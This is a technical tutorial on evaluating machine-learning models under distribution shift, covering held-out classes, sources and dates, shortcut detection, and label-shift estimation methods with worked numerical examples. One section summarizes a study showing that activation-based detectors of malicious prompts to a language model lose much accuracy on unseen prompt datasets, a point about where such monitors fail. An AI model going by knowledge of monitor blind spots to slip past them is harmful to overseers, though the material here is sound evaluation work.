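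If a check suggests that a held-out class leaked into training, the evaluator should search the training records and remove the class only if they confirm the leak. The evaluator can use an unrelated network to measure overlap, name that network, and keep the overlapping classes in the test.

### Matching symptoms to causes

Some low scores have simpler explanations. Lu and Yan had to reverse the output of one detector, GraphDE, because it gives the probability that a graph is normal. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, found that the noise setting can also reverse a detector's ranking. Their detector adds noise to an image and measures how far the image's features move, assuming that generated images move further than real ones. For images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the AUROC was 0.53 with very little noise, 0.41 with more and 0.15 with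 a lot. At the middle level, only two of seven image generators scored below 0.5, whereas a sign error would have flipped all seven.

An evaluator who sees scores near or below 0.5 can work through the causes in this order:

1. If every new class scores below 0.5, check for a reversed score or swapped labels. Compare the average raw scores of familiar and new inputs, and confirm which class the loading code actually used for training.
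2. If only some classes score low, look for them in the training records and the fit set. If one appears there, retrain without it and refit the detector.
3. If the records are missing, run the supervised probe. A probe score of at least 0.95 with detectors below 0.65 suggests a leak, but it could also be a hard new class. Replace the class if its history remains unknown.
4. If there is no sign of a leak, vary the detector's settings. If the ranking reverses, choose the setting on separate validation data and repeat the test.
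5. If some classes still score above 0.5 and others below, measure neighbourhood class leakage. A high value points to overlap. Report the AUROC for each class without flipping any.
6. If the probe also has trouble with a class, the class is probably just hard to tell apart from the known ones. Keep it in the test.

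## Building a test from held-out sources, groups and dates

Familiar classes may also come from an unfamiliar source. A tumour classifier used at a new hospital still has to label tissue slides "tumour" or "normal", but the laboratory there may prepare and scan them differently. Each slide has a correct label that the classifier can output, so the evaluator can measure accuracy directly, without a detector. The evaluator holds out all the data from one source, trains the model on data from the others, and compares its accuracy on the held-out source with its accuracy on data from the training sources that was not used in training.

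### Choosing the unit to hold out

The usual alternative is a random split, which puts data from every origin in both the training and test sets. Suppose wildlife cameras take photographs in bursts of three, and the evaluator picks 20% of all photographs at random for testing. A test photograph has no near-copy in the training set only if the other two photographs in its burst were also picked, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The other 96% of test photographs have a near-copy in the training set, so a model can label them by memorizing the training photographs from the same burst.

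Keeping each burst of photos entirely in the training set or the test set stops near-identical frames from appearing in both. But photos from the same camera still show the same trees from the same angle, so a model could learn that one clearing usually has deer. To test the model on new places, the evaluator has to hold out whole cameras. The unit to hold out depends on the claim, so the evaluator would hold out patients to test a claim about new patients at the same hospitals, and whole hospitals to test a claim about new hospitals.

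Holding out one hospital gives only one example of how a model performs at a new hospital, so it is better to hold out several and report each result. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticizes the standard protocol for defining its goal with a single test domain, such as one hospital, and for not addressing pretrained weights. Those weights may come from training on images much like those in the held-out domain.

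The evaluator also needs a way to choose the model's settings without looking at the test domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a training method is incomplete until its designers specify one. The paper introduces DomainBed, a testbed of seven datasets with several domains each. Carefully implemented ordinary training did as well on it as methods designed specifically for new domains.

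### WILDS and its successors

The main benchmarks of this kind have been DomainBed and WILDS. WILDS, released in 2021, includes wildlife photographs with held-out cameras, satellite images with held-out years and regions, and tissue slides with held-out hospitals. Each of its datasets has one fixed split into training and test data, whereas DomainBed holds out each domain in turn.

Later collections have reused parts of WILDS. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes six WILDS datasets among its 29 test datasets and supplies 1,444 trained models, so that other researchers need not train their own. It tests ten methods for predicting a model's accuracy on a new source without labels from that source. The methods mostly worked on artificially corrupted images but generally failed on natural changes such as a new camera location. Evaluators therefore still need some labelled cases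 from a new hospital to know how a model performs there, and blurring old images is a poor substitute.

### Malicious prompts from unseen datasets

The choice of split can greatly change a result. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets holding about 105,000 prompts for language models, 47% of them malicious. A linear classifier had to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones using the activations (internal numbers) of the language model Llama-3.1-8B as it processed each prompt. In the AUROC calculation, malicious prompts take the place of new inputs.

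Fomin first ran ordinary cross-validation, which divides all the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The AUROC was 0.996, and it was 0.997 on the official test sets for six of the datasets. Fomin then held out each dataset in turn, after merging two that gave the language model identical instructions. The AUROC fell to 0.912, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. With three other language models, the AUROC was between 8.0 and 16.5 points lower than in cross-validation (on a scale of 100).

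The 0.912 pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, whose scales may not match, and this could account for part of the drop. But accuracy on single datasets, which involves no pooling, also fell:

| Dataset | Malicious prompts | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
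| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences such as SafeGuard's mean little.

### What the classifiers learned from dataset identity

After the merger, six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a classifier that recognizes which dataset a prompt came from can often label it correctly. Suppose a classifier recognized only the dataset and scored each prompt by that dataset's share of malicious prompts. Based on the sizes and proportions that Fomin lists, its AUROC in cross-validation would be about 0.97, although it could not distinguish malicious from harmless prompts within any dataset.

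The datasets are easy to recognize. Fomin trained another linear classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations and 96.6% of the time using the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

The Enron emails, which are all harmless, suggest how this knowledge can mislead. The classifier raised false alarms on 0.8% of the test emails when Enron was in the training data and on 17.4% when it was not. Two of the remaining datasets contain emails and are almost entirely malicious, so the classifier may have learned to treat the email format as a warning sign.

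To find such features, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight after leaving out each dataset:

retention = smallest value, over all left-out datasets, of (weight without the dataset / weight with every dataset)

A retention near 1 means the feature's weight stays about the same whichever dataset is left out. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5, and one kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out. The share of features below the cutoff rises from 14% to 56% as the cutoff rises from 0.3 to 0.7.

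Deleting the 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points because other features carried similar information, and Fomin does not claim that the 14 caused the gap. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the datasets lowered held-out accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to identify malicious prompts, so it's hard to remove the dataset information without making detection worse.

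Accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain a fair number of both kinds of prompt, so single-class datasets don't fully explain the drop. Holding out whole datasets may even be too lenient. About a tenth of the prompts were exact copies shared between datasets, all of them harmless, and holding out one dataset leaves the copies in the others. It also leaves similar datasets in the training data. When Fomin held out two collections of plainly harmful requests one at a time, accuracy on them averaged 71.1%, but it fell to 44.6% when both were held out together. To support a claim about a new category of prompt, a test would need to hold out the whole category.

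### Whether a held-out group is new at all

A group can be missing from the training data and still resemble it closely. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, using over 700 tests built from three materials databases, the largest with about a million entries. In each test, they trained models on everything except one group, such as all materials containing magnesium, any element from one row of the periodic table, or all materials with one type of crystal symmetry. They skipped groups with fewer than 200 materials.

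The models mainly had to predict formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. The researchers scored them with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the test set's average, and negative for anything worse. In the single-element tests on the Materials Project database, ALIGNN, a neural network that treats a crystal as a graph of atoms and bonds, scored above 0.95 for 85% of the elements. XGBoost, a much simpler method based on decision trees, scored above 0.95 for 68%. The clear failures were hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

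These results are less surprising given how the models represent elements. Most of the models describe an element by properties such as its row, its column and how strongly it attracts electrons, so a missing element falls between neighbours seen in training and the model can interpolate. Li and colleagues also ran a smaller version of the test, with about 1,200 structures made only of the six elements from chromium to copper. XGBoost scored between 0.87 and 0.93 on the left-out element, against 0.93 for a random split. A language model that received each element's name as text, without these properties, did worst in most of the tests that left out a single element.

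To measure whether test materials lay near the training data, the researchers

1. took the list of numbers that represents each material inside the model, or the hand-designed descriptors in the case of XGBoost;
2. compressed each list to a point on a flat map with UMAP, a method that tries to keep near neighbours together;
3. spread a small bell curve around every training point and added the curves up, which gives a density at each place on the map;
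4. counted a test material as inside the training region if the density at its point was above 0.001.

| Held-out materials | Database | Share inside the training region |
|---|---|---|
| Containing magnesium | JARVIS | 76% |
| Containing oxygen | JARVIS | 13% |
| Containing hydrogen | OQMD | 13% |
| Five or more elements | Materials Project | 92% |
| Any element from the fifth row | Materials Project | 93% |

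R² was above 0.9 for the few oxygen compounds inside the training region and close to 0 for those outside it. Of the materials with five or more elements, 92% were inside the training region, so interpolation is a more likely explanation for large models' success on them than the emergent ability other researchers had proposed.

The effect of adding training data supports the distinction. ALIGNN's error on materials with five or more elements fell steadily as the training set grew, but its error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold when the training set grew from 10,000 to a million materials. An evaluator who tested only the easy groups would conclude that more data improves performance on new chemistry in general.

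In the first four rows of the table, the boundary depends on the model under test, because the map uses ALIGNN's internal features. The fifth row uses descriptors that people designed, which makes it a better example for evaluators to follow. The flat map and the cutoff of 0.001 are also arbitrary, and density correlates only loosely with error. It seems best to keep calling magnesium compounds new, because the evaluator defined them as new in advance, and to report the share of them inside the training region as a measure of how demanding the test is.

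Crystal symmetry was a poor way to choose groups. A slight distortion turns a cubic crystal into one of another type, so removing every cubic crystal leaves near-copies in the training data. ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in every test that held out one detailed symmetry class. With crystals grouped by structural similarity instead, it still scored above 0.95 on all but one group, where it scored 0.86.

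### Splitting by date

A date split puts data from before some date in the training set and later data in the test set. The training data must all come first, because a model trained on February and April and tested on March is interpolating again. Li, DeCost and colleagues (2022) trained models on the 2018 version of the Materials Project and found that their predictions could be severely worse for new compounds in the 2021 version. Some models did worse on these compounds than in most tests that removed a single element from the training data.

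The date alone doesn't reveal the cause. Chemists may have turned to different kinds of compound after 2018, but confirming this would require examining the compounds they added. Dates are still easy to record and independent of the model, and splitting by date matches how people use models, on inputs that arrive after training. Evaluators of language models likewise collect questions dated after a model's training cutoff. The relevant date is when the material first appeared, because a new file can contain old compounds.

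### Whether new datasets expose shortcuts

Evaluators often hold out a source to test whether a model relies on shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but are not what the task is about. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns from pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, and then labels any animal on grass a cow.

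A new dataset exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, tested this for question answering, where a model must pick the answer out of a passage. They ranked models trained on the SQuAD dataset by accuracy on five other datasets, and separately by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. They measured reliance on each shortcut as the drop in accuracy from SQuAD validation questions the shortcut can solve to those it can't.

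They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last column below gives the average drop for a model trained on each dataset instead of SQuAD, so a high figure means heavy reliance on shortcuts.

| Dataset | τ with the shortcut ranking | Drop after training on the dataset |
|---|---|---|
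| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (familiar data) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Ranking models by their TriviaQA scores put about 90% of the pairs in the same order as the shortcut ranking. For NaturalQuestions scores, the figure was about 55%, which is little better than chance and much worse than for accuracy on SQuAD. SQuAD has some advantage here, because the researchers measured reliance on shortcuts with SQuAD questions. Even so, an evaluator who chose the "most robust" model by its score on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could have picked one that relied on shortcuts 23% more than the best model.

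Shared shortcuts are part of the explanation. Models trained on any of the other five datasets showed some reliance on the same shortcuts, and a shortcut that works on two datasets can raise accuracy on both. But this can't explain everything, because models trained on TriviaQA learn the shortcuts strongly, yet testing on TriviaQA is also the best way to reveal them. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the unusual formatting of SearchQA and NaturalQuestions matters more, because models may lose points there for mishandling section markers or references. The study covers only five shortcuts in one task, so it shows that testing on a new dataset can miss shortcuts, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

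### Accuracy on the line

Across many tests, the models that do best on familiar data also do best on shifted data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports this for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and for the satellite and wildlife images in WILDS. When the two accuracies are plotted against each other on a suitable scale, the models fall close to a rising straight line. This pattern describes the order of the models, not how much accuracy they lose, so it could hold even if every model lost 20 percentage points at a new hospital.

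Many researchers took the pattern as evidence that shortcuts seldom do harm in practice, because models that relied on harmful shortcuts should rank high on familiar data and low on shifted data. However, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, found such cases on the tissue slides in WILDS and on four of five other datasets.

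A line can also rise when models rely heavily on shortcuts. For example, one model might recognize cows and camels by shape and be right 90% of the time everywhere, while another looks only at the background. In the training data, 95% of the animals appear against their usual background.

| Model | Familiar data | New source, 92% on usual ground | New source, 50% on usual ground |
|---|---|---|---|
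| Uses shape | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Uses background | 95% | 92% | 50% |

At the source in the third column, the background model is still more accurate, so the evaluator sees "accuracy on the line", where the model that does better in distribution also does better out of distribution. The evaluator can detect the shortcut only at sources where fewer than 90% of animals appear on their usual background.

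Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this point in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on shortcuts, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition, that the link between shortcut and label must reverse or become much weaker in the new data. Salaudeen and colleagues still found accuracy on the line in most of the leading datasets they audited, so they call these tests misspecified for measuring robustness to shortcuts. They recommend looking for events that break old associations, such as a pandemic.

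Whether a test is "misspecified" depends on its purpose. If a hospital wants to know how accurate a model will be on its own patients, a held-out hospital that resembles it is a good test whether or not the line appears. An association that holds at every hospital is arguably not spurious, but an average can hide the patients for whom it fails. In one set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube may do well at any hospital where doctors treat the condition this way, and still miss patients who haven't been diagnosed yet.

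Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such hidden groups in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and used an algorithm, OODSelect, to look for a subset of the shifted data on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy. In the chest X-ray test, they trained models on four collections and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across models, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the new images was 0.86 for the full set but −0.60 for a subset of 55,000 images (77%).

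Both figures can be true because a gain on the remaining images can outweigh a loss on the subset. If a better model loses 2 points on the 77% and gains 10 on the other 23%, its overall accuracy rises by 0.23 × 10 − 0.77 × 2, or about 0.8 points.

A search like this will always find something, so the controls matter. The researchers chose each subset with one group of models and measured the correlation on others. The pattern weakened but persisted when the two groups had entirely different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. Choosing the images farthest from the training data in CLIP's features did not find these subsets, which suggests that distance from the training data and shortcut failure need separate tests. The subsets varied widely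 in size. In a test on sketches of objects, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation held only 6% of the images.

It is less clear what the subsets consist of. In the X-ray subset, 68% of the images carried a label for certain conditions of the lung's lining, compared with 61% overall, so that label accounts for only a little of the difference. Because OODSelect picks images by the models' errors, comparing models by their accuracy on its subsets would be biased, as with the filtered benchmarks described earlier. The subsets are more useful for suggesting features to test. If a radiologist notices that few of the patients in a subset have chest tubes, the evaluator can split the whole held-out hospital by that feature and report accuracy for patients with and without a tube.

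## Testing with changed class proportions

A held-out hospital may differ from the training hospitals in its scanners, its patients and its class proportions (here, the share of patients who are ill) all at once. To measure the effect of class proportions alone, an evaluator has to change them and keep everything else the same. This is a test of label shift, where P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not. Much of the work on label shift uses other names. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) lists "prior probability shift", "target shift" and "class-prior change" among them.

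### Resampling within classes

The procedure needs labelled data from the training distribution.

1. Split the data into training, validation and test pools before any resampling, so that copies of one input can't end up in two pools.
2. Choose the target proportions, Q(y).
3. Pick a class at random according to Q(y), then pick an input at random from that class in the test pool. Repeat until the batch is full.
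4. Hide the labels from the system under test and keep them for scoring.

Sampling at random within each class keeps P(x|y) the same. An evaluator who reaches 20% positives by picking the clearest positive X-rays changes how the positive class looks as well as its share.

If the system is a fixed classifier, its accuracy can be worked out without any resampling. Call the share of a class that the classifier labels correctly its recall. Label shift leaves every recall unchanged, so

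accuracy = sum over classes of Q(y) × recall of y

A classifier that is right on 90% of positives and 80% of negatives is 85% accurate on a balanced test and 82% accurate when a fifth of the inputs are positive. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* points out that accuracy cannot fall below the lowest class recall, which is 80% here.

Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, held P(x|y) exactly fixed with generated images. They trained a separate generative model for each class (cats, dogs and wild animals), then changed only how many pictures came from each model. Accuracy stayed between 97.4% and 97.7% as the proportions moved from 40/35/25 to 70/20/10. Adding random noise to the pictures changed the distribution by a comparable KL divergence but cut accuracy to about 77%. The formula predicts nearly constant accuracy when all the recalls are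 nearly equal, as they probably were here. A classifier with recalls of 99% and 60% would have been far more sensitive to the proportions.

Resampled batches are needed when the system uses the batch as a whole, for example to estimate the new proportions or to keep training on unlabelled inputs.

### Choosing the proportions

Lipton and colleagues describe three ways to set the proportions, and González and colleagues describe a fourth that is common for two-class problems.

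| Protocol | Procedure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Knock-out | Remove a fraction δ of one class from the training and validation data | A class that was rarer in training than in use |
| Tweak-one | Give one class a share ρ and divide the rest evenly | One class becoming rare or dominant |
| Dirichlet | Draw all the shares at random, with α controlling how uneven they are | Changes in many classes at once |
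| Artificial prevalence | Move the positive share through a grid, such as 0%, 5%, …, 100% | The whole range for two classes |

Knock-out removes a fraction δ of one class's training examples and leaves the test set unchanged. With ten equally common classes and δ = 0.5, the reduced class makes up 5.3% of the training data and 10% of the test data, so it is 1.9 times as common in the test data as in the training data. At δ = 0.9, it is 9.1 times as common. At δ = 1, the class has no training examples, so the evaluation tests semantic shift rather than label shift.

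Tweak-one assigns a fraction ρ of the batch to one class and divides the rest equally among the others. With ten classes and ρ = 0.5, one class gets half the batch and the other nine get 5.6% each. On CIFAR-10, Lipton and colleagues varied ρ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and averaged the results over all ten choices of the tweaked class. Because the other classes are always equal, this protocol never produces a batch in which two classes dominate.

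The Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over sets of proportions. For k classes with shares π₁ to π_k and the same α for each, its density is proportional to

π₁^(α−1) × π₂^(α−1) × … × π_k^(α−1)

At α = 1, every set of proportions is equally likely. Smaller values tend to produce batches with one or two large classes, and larger values tend to produce nearly even batches. The table shows an example draw for five classes, along with the standard deviation of each class's share, which averages 20%.

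| α | Example of a draw | Standard deviation of a share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0%, 83%, 1%, 16%, 0% | 33 points |
| 1 | 10%, 41%, 18%, 3%, 28% | 16 points |
| 10 | 16%, 24%, 19%, 27%, 14% | 6 points |

The same α can mean different things in different papers. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) multiplies α by each class's original share. Taken literally, its formula makes α = 10 with ten equal classes the same as α = 1 above, so evaluators should publish the actual class proportions.

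With two classes, the artificial-prevalence protocol needs 21 settings to cover the possible class proportions in steps of 5%. With ten classes, it would need more than ten million, so researchers instead draw the proportions at random, for example from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 1.

*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) also uses a "shuffled long-tail" test. In the training set, each class is smaller than the next most common one by a constant factor. The test set has the same pattern of sizes, but in a random order across classes, so a class common in training may be rare in the test.

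### Checking that P(x|y) is unchanged

When the source and target data come from the same pool, this check mainly finds mistakes in the sampling code. It matters more when the target data come from a different pool, such as data from a later year.

An evaluator with labels for the target data can compare the classifier's outputs within each class. If P(x|y) is the same in the training and target distributions, the classifier should label the same share of positives "positive" in both, apart from chance. A fall from 90% to 78% would show that the positives have changed. Equal rates are weaker evidence that they haven't, because inputs can change without changing the predicted labels. A stricter check is to train a second classifier, one class at a time, to distinguish target inputs from training inputs. If P(x|y) is the same, its AUROC on fresh examples should be close to 0.5.

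When target labels are unavailable, Lipton and colleagues suggest estimating the new class proportions, weighting the training inputs to match them, and measuring the maximum mean discrepancy between the weighted inputs and the target inputs. If the discrepancy is larger than sampling error can explain, no change in proportions accounts for the difference.

### Black-box shift estimation

Lipton and colleagues' method, black-box shift estimation, recovers the new proportions from a classifier's predictions on unlabelled inputs. Write ŷ for the predicted label, and p and q for probabilities in the training and target data. The prediction depends only on the input, so if p(x|y) = q(x|y), the classifier also makes the same mistakes at the same rates within each class: q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y). Adding up over the classes gives

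q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) · q(y) = Σ p(ŷ, y) · w(y), where w(y) = q(y) / p(y)

The numbers p(ŷ, y) form the confusion matrix C, which the evaluator measures on labelled validation data. The evaluator can also count how often each label is predicted in the target batch, which gives a list μ. The only unknowns are the weights w, and the solution is

w = C⁻¹ μ

Take the classifier from before, which says "positive" for 90% of positives and 20% of negatives, and suppose the training data were balanced. In the target batch it says "positive" for 34% of inputs. The two equations are

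0.45 · w(positive) + 0.10 · w(negative) = 0.34

0.05 · w(positive) + 0.40 · w(negative) = 0.66

The weights are 0.4 and 1.6, so positives make up 0.4 × 50% = 20% of the batch. With two classes there is a shortcut:

positive share = (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.20

Accuracy has moved from 85% to 82%, with nothing new in any input.

Besides a fixed P(x|y), the method requires that every target class occur in the training data and that C be invertible. For two classes, C is invertible if the classifier predicts "positive" at different rates for positives and negatives. A small difference between those rates magnifies sampling error. With 500 target inputs, the 34% has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and dividing by 0.70 raises this to 3.0 points. If the classifier predicted "positive" for 55% of positives and 50% of negatives, the standard error would be about 45 points, too large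 for the estimate to be useful.

Noise can also produce a negative weight for a rare class, and Lipton and colleagues set such weights to zero. If the classifier never predicts a rare class, they suggest using the classifier's average probabilities instead of its predicted labels, or merging that class with another. They also advise testing for a shift before correcting for one, because an unnecessary correction adds error.

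### Proportions that change over time

For a streaming test, the evaluator sets a schedule of class proportions and samples each day's inputs to match. Flu might make up 80% of a clinic's cases in January and 10% in July, with hay fever making up the rest. A gradual schedule tests how closely a method follows a trend, while a sudden jump tests how quickly it recovers.

Lipton and colleagues note a trade-off in estimating from a recent window of inputs, since a longer window reduces sampling error but lags further behind the current proportions. Suppose the clinic sees 20 patients a day, flu's share rises by one point a day, and the classifier has the same error rates as above. A 30-day window gives a standard error of about 3 points but lags the current share by 14.5 points on average. A five-day window lags by only 2 points, but its standard error is about 7 points.

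Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift*, update the classifier after every input. In the example, a "positive" prediction counts as an estimated positive share of (1 − 0.20)/0.70 = 1.14, and a "negative" one as (0 − 0.20)/0.70 = −0.29. Neither is a possible share, but if 34% of the predictions are "positive", the estimates average 0.20. They feed these estimates into standard methods for learning from a stream, which they tested on CIFAR-10 with simulated changes in class proportions and on research papers whose subject mix had changed over the years. Online gradient descent, which takes small steps that reduce the estimated error, had the best average accuracy.

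Some studies of online label shift score a method by its regret, which is its average error minus that of the best fixed adjustment chosen with knowledge of the whole data stream. This standard can be lenient. If flu's share of cases swings between 80% and 10%, any fixed adjustment suits only part of the year, and a method could beat it while still following the seasons poorly. Reporting the error for each period would show where the method falls behind.

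### Other estimators

The main alternative to inverting a confusion matrix is expectation maximization (EM). It takes the training proportions as its first estimate, uses the ratio rule given earlier to adjust each input's class probabilities to that estimate, averages the adjusted probabilities over the batch to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing much. Unlike the confusion-matrix method, EM requires well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that among inputs given a 70% chance of being positive, about 70% are positive. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, EM has done better in past comparisons when researchers calibrated the classifier carefully.

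That paper proposes a method that uses only each input's most probable label. It takes the class mix among the most confident predictions as a first estimate. If the lowest recall on validation data is 80%, it starts with the most confident 80% of the batch. It then processes the rest from most to least confident, adjusting each prediction with the current estimate and adding the resulting label to the count. The method beat EM on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, at various levels of shift and calibration. It relies on confident predictions being nearly always right, and two fairly easy ten-class datasets are a weak test of that assumption.

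Hu and Barria's estimator treats the unknown proportions as a draw from a Dirichlet distribution and fits that distribution's parameters along with the proportions. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the KL divergence between the estimated and true proportions was up to 40% lower than for earlier methods, and up to 12% lower for a streaming version. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) replaces the matrix inversion with constraints that the weights must satisfy, and proves that this gives tighter confidence regions for the weights.

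### An unseen class in the batch

All of these estimators divide the whole batch among the known classes. Suppose that 10% of the target inputs belong to a class absent from training, and that the classifier calls 60% of those "positive". The other 90% are as before, a fifth of them positive. The classifier now says "positive" for

0.9 × 34% + 0.1 × 60% = 36.6%

of the batch, and the estimated positive share is (0.366 − 0.20)/0.70 = 23.7%.

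| | True share of all inputs | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 18% | 23.7% |
| Negative | 72% | 76.3% |
| Unseen class | 10% | 0% |

The estimator has added 5.7 points of the unseen class to the positives and 4.3 to the negatives. As in the earlier example with aeroplanes, this error cannot be detected from the estimate. For this classifier, the estimate would be impossible only if the "positive" rate fell below 20% or rose above 90%. If the classifier labelled 34% of the unseen class "positive", the overall rate would not change.

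More detailed outputs can reveal that something is wrong. Suppose the classifier is unsure about 10% of positives, 10% of negatives and 50% of the unseen class. Any mix of the known classes gives 10% unsure inputs, but a batch with 10% of its inputs from the unseen class gives 14%. With 500 inputs, that excess is about three standard errors. If the unseen class made up only 1% of the batch, the excess would be 0.4 points, and an evaluator would need about 50,000 inputs for equally strong evidence. The evaluator also can't tell from the excess alone what caused it, because blurred pictures of known classes could produce it too.

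A label-shift test can show how a system performs when known classes become more or less common, but not whether it would detect an unknown class. An accurate estimate of the known classes' proportions is not evidence that other classes are absent.

### Open-set label shift

In their work on open-set label shift, Garg and colleagues treat a new class as one whose share rises from zero. They aim to estimate the share of every class, including the new one, from labelled training data and unlabelled target data.

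This is sometimes impossible. In the example, the estimator absorbed the unseen class as if 57% of it were positive and 43% negative. If its inputs really looked like a random draw from such a mix, no amount of unlabelled data could distinguish the new class from a change in the known proportions. Garg and colleagues prove that an answer requires at least some region of inputs where the new class never occurs and where the known classes can be told apart statistically. They call this weak positivity and show that it is necessary but not sufficient. Either of two stronger conditions is enough:

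- *Strong positivity.* For each known class, there are some inputs that only that class produces.
- *Separability.* The new class never produces an input that a known class could produce, and the distributions of the known classes are linearly independent, so that none is a weighted combination of the others.

Strong positivity makes the class shares simple to calculate. Suppose 30% of positive X-rays show a sign that occurs in no other class, and 40% of negative ones show a different sign, also unique to their class. If 5.4% of the X-rays in the target batch show the positive sign and 28.8% show the negative one, then positives make up 5.4/30 = 18% of the batch and negatives make up 28.8/40 = 72%. The remaining 10% belong to the unseen class.

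In practice, nobody supplies a list of such signs. Garg and colleagues instead use inputs that a classifier assigns to one class with very high probability, assuming that nearly all of them belong to that class. Their method, PULSE, uses these inputs to estimate the relative proportions of the known classes and resamples the training data to match. It then trains a second classifier to separate the resampled data from the target batch, and estimates the new class's share of the batch from this classifier's outputs.

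They tested PULSE on seven datasets of images, text, gene data and medical pictures, making the new class by merging randomly chosen classes. PULSE's estimate of the new class's share was off by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, 7.8 on CIFAR-100 and between 4.3 and 6.1 on the others. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy over all classes was 86.1%, compared with 67.1% for the unadapted classifier, which can't output the new class. On CIFAR-100, a plain classifier trained to separate training from target inputs estimated the share more accurately than PULSE, to within 4.6 points, but was much less accurate at labelling the inputs.

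The new class was large in these tests, from 22% of the data on CIFAR-10 to 64% on the gene dataset. An error of five points is tolerable at that size, but it would be five times the true share of a new disease affecting 1% of patients. PULSE also assumes that the new class stays out of the high-confidence region, but classifiers are sometimes very confident about inputs from classes they have never seen. Garg and colleagues list the failure of this assumption among the method's main limits.

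### When appearance changes too

Real shifts rarely change only the class proportions. RLSbench gives the example of COVID-19, where the share of positive cases changed along with treatments, patients' ages and the virus itself.

Hidden subclasses often cause a class's appearance to change along with its proportion. González and colleagues describe ecologists who count broad groups of plankton in photographs. A group often becomes more common because one of its species has multiplied, which also changes the group's average appearance. If every species still looks the same as before, the shift is a pure label shift for species but not for groups.

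One experiment used Amazon reviews to test estimates of the share of positive reviews. Two thirds of the positive training reviews were about books and one third about electronics. The experiment changed the target proportions by adding or removing only positive book reviews, which also changed the mix of books and electronics among the positive reviews. The corrected estimates were less accurate than under pure label shift, while simply counting the "positive" predictions was more accurate than under pure label shift.

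An invented example shows how both can happen. A classifier recognizes 96% of positive book reviews and 78% of positive electronics reviews, which comes to 90% of all positive reviews in the training data. It also labels 20% of negative reviews as positive. In the target data, 25% of reviews are actually positive.

| Positive reviews in the target | "Positive" predictions | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
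| Same mix as in training | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Electronics only | 34.5% | 20.7% |

The corrected estimate was exact before and is now off by 4.3 points. The plain count is still less accurate, but its error has fallen from 12.5 to 9.5 points because two mistakes partly cancel.

Correction can also make estimates worse. González and colleagues trained on electronics reviews and tested on book reviews, with half the reviews positive in both. The plain count was off by 10.7 points on average, the confusion-matrix correction by 14.7 and EM by 20.0. Both corrections estimated a change in proportions that had not happened. When the mix of products changed less and the positive share fell from 50% to 25%, EM was again much better than the plain count.

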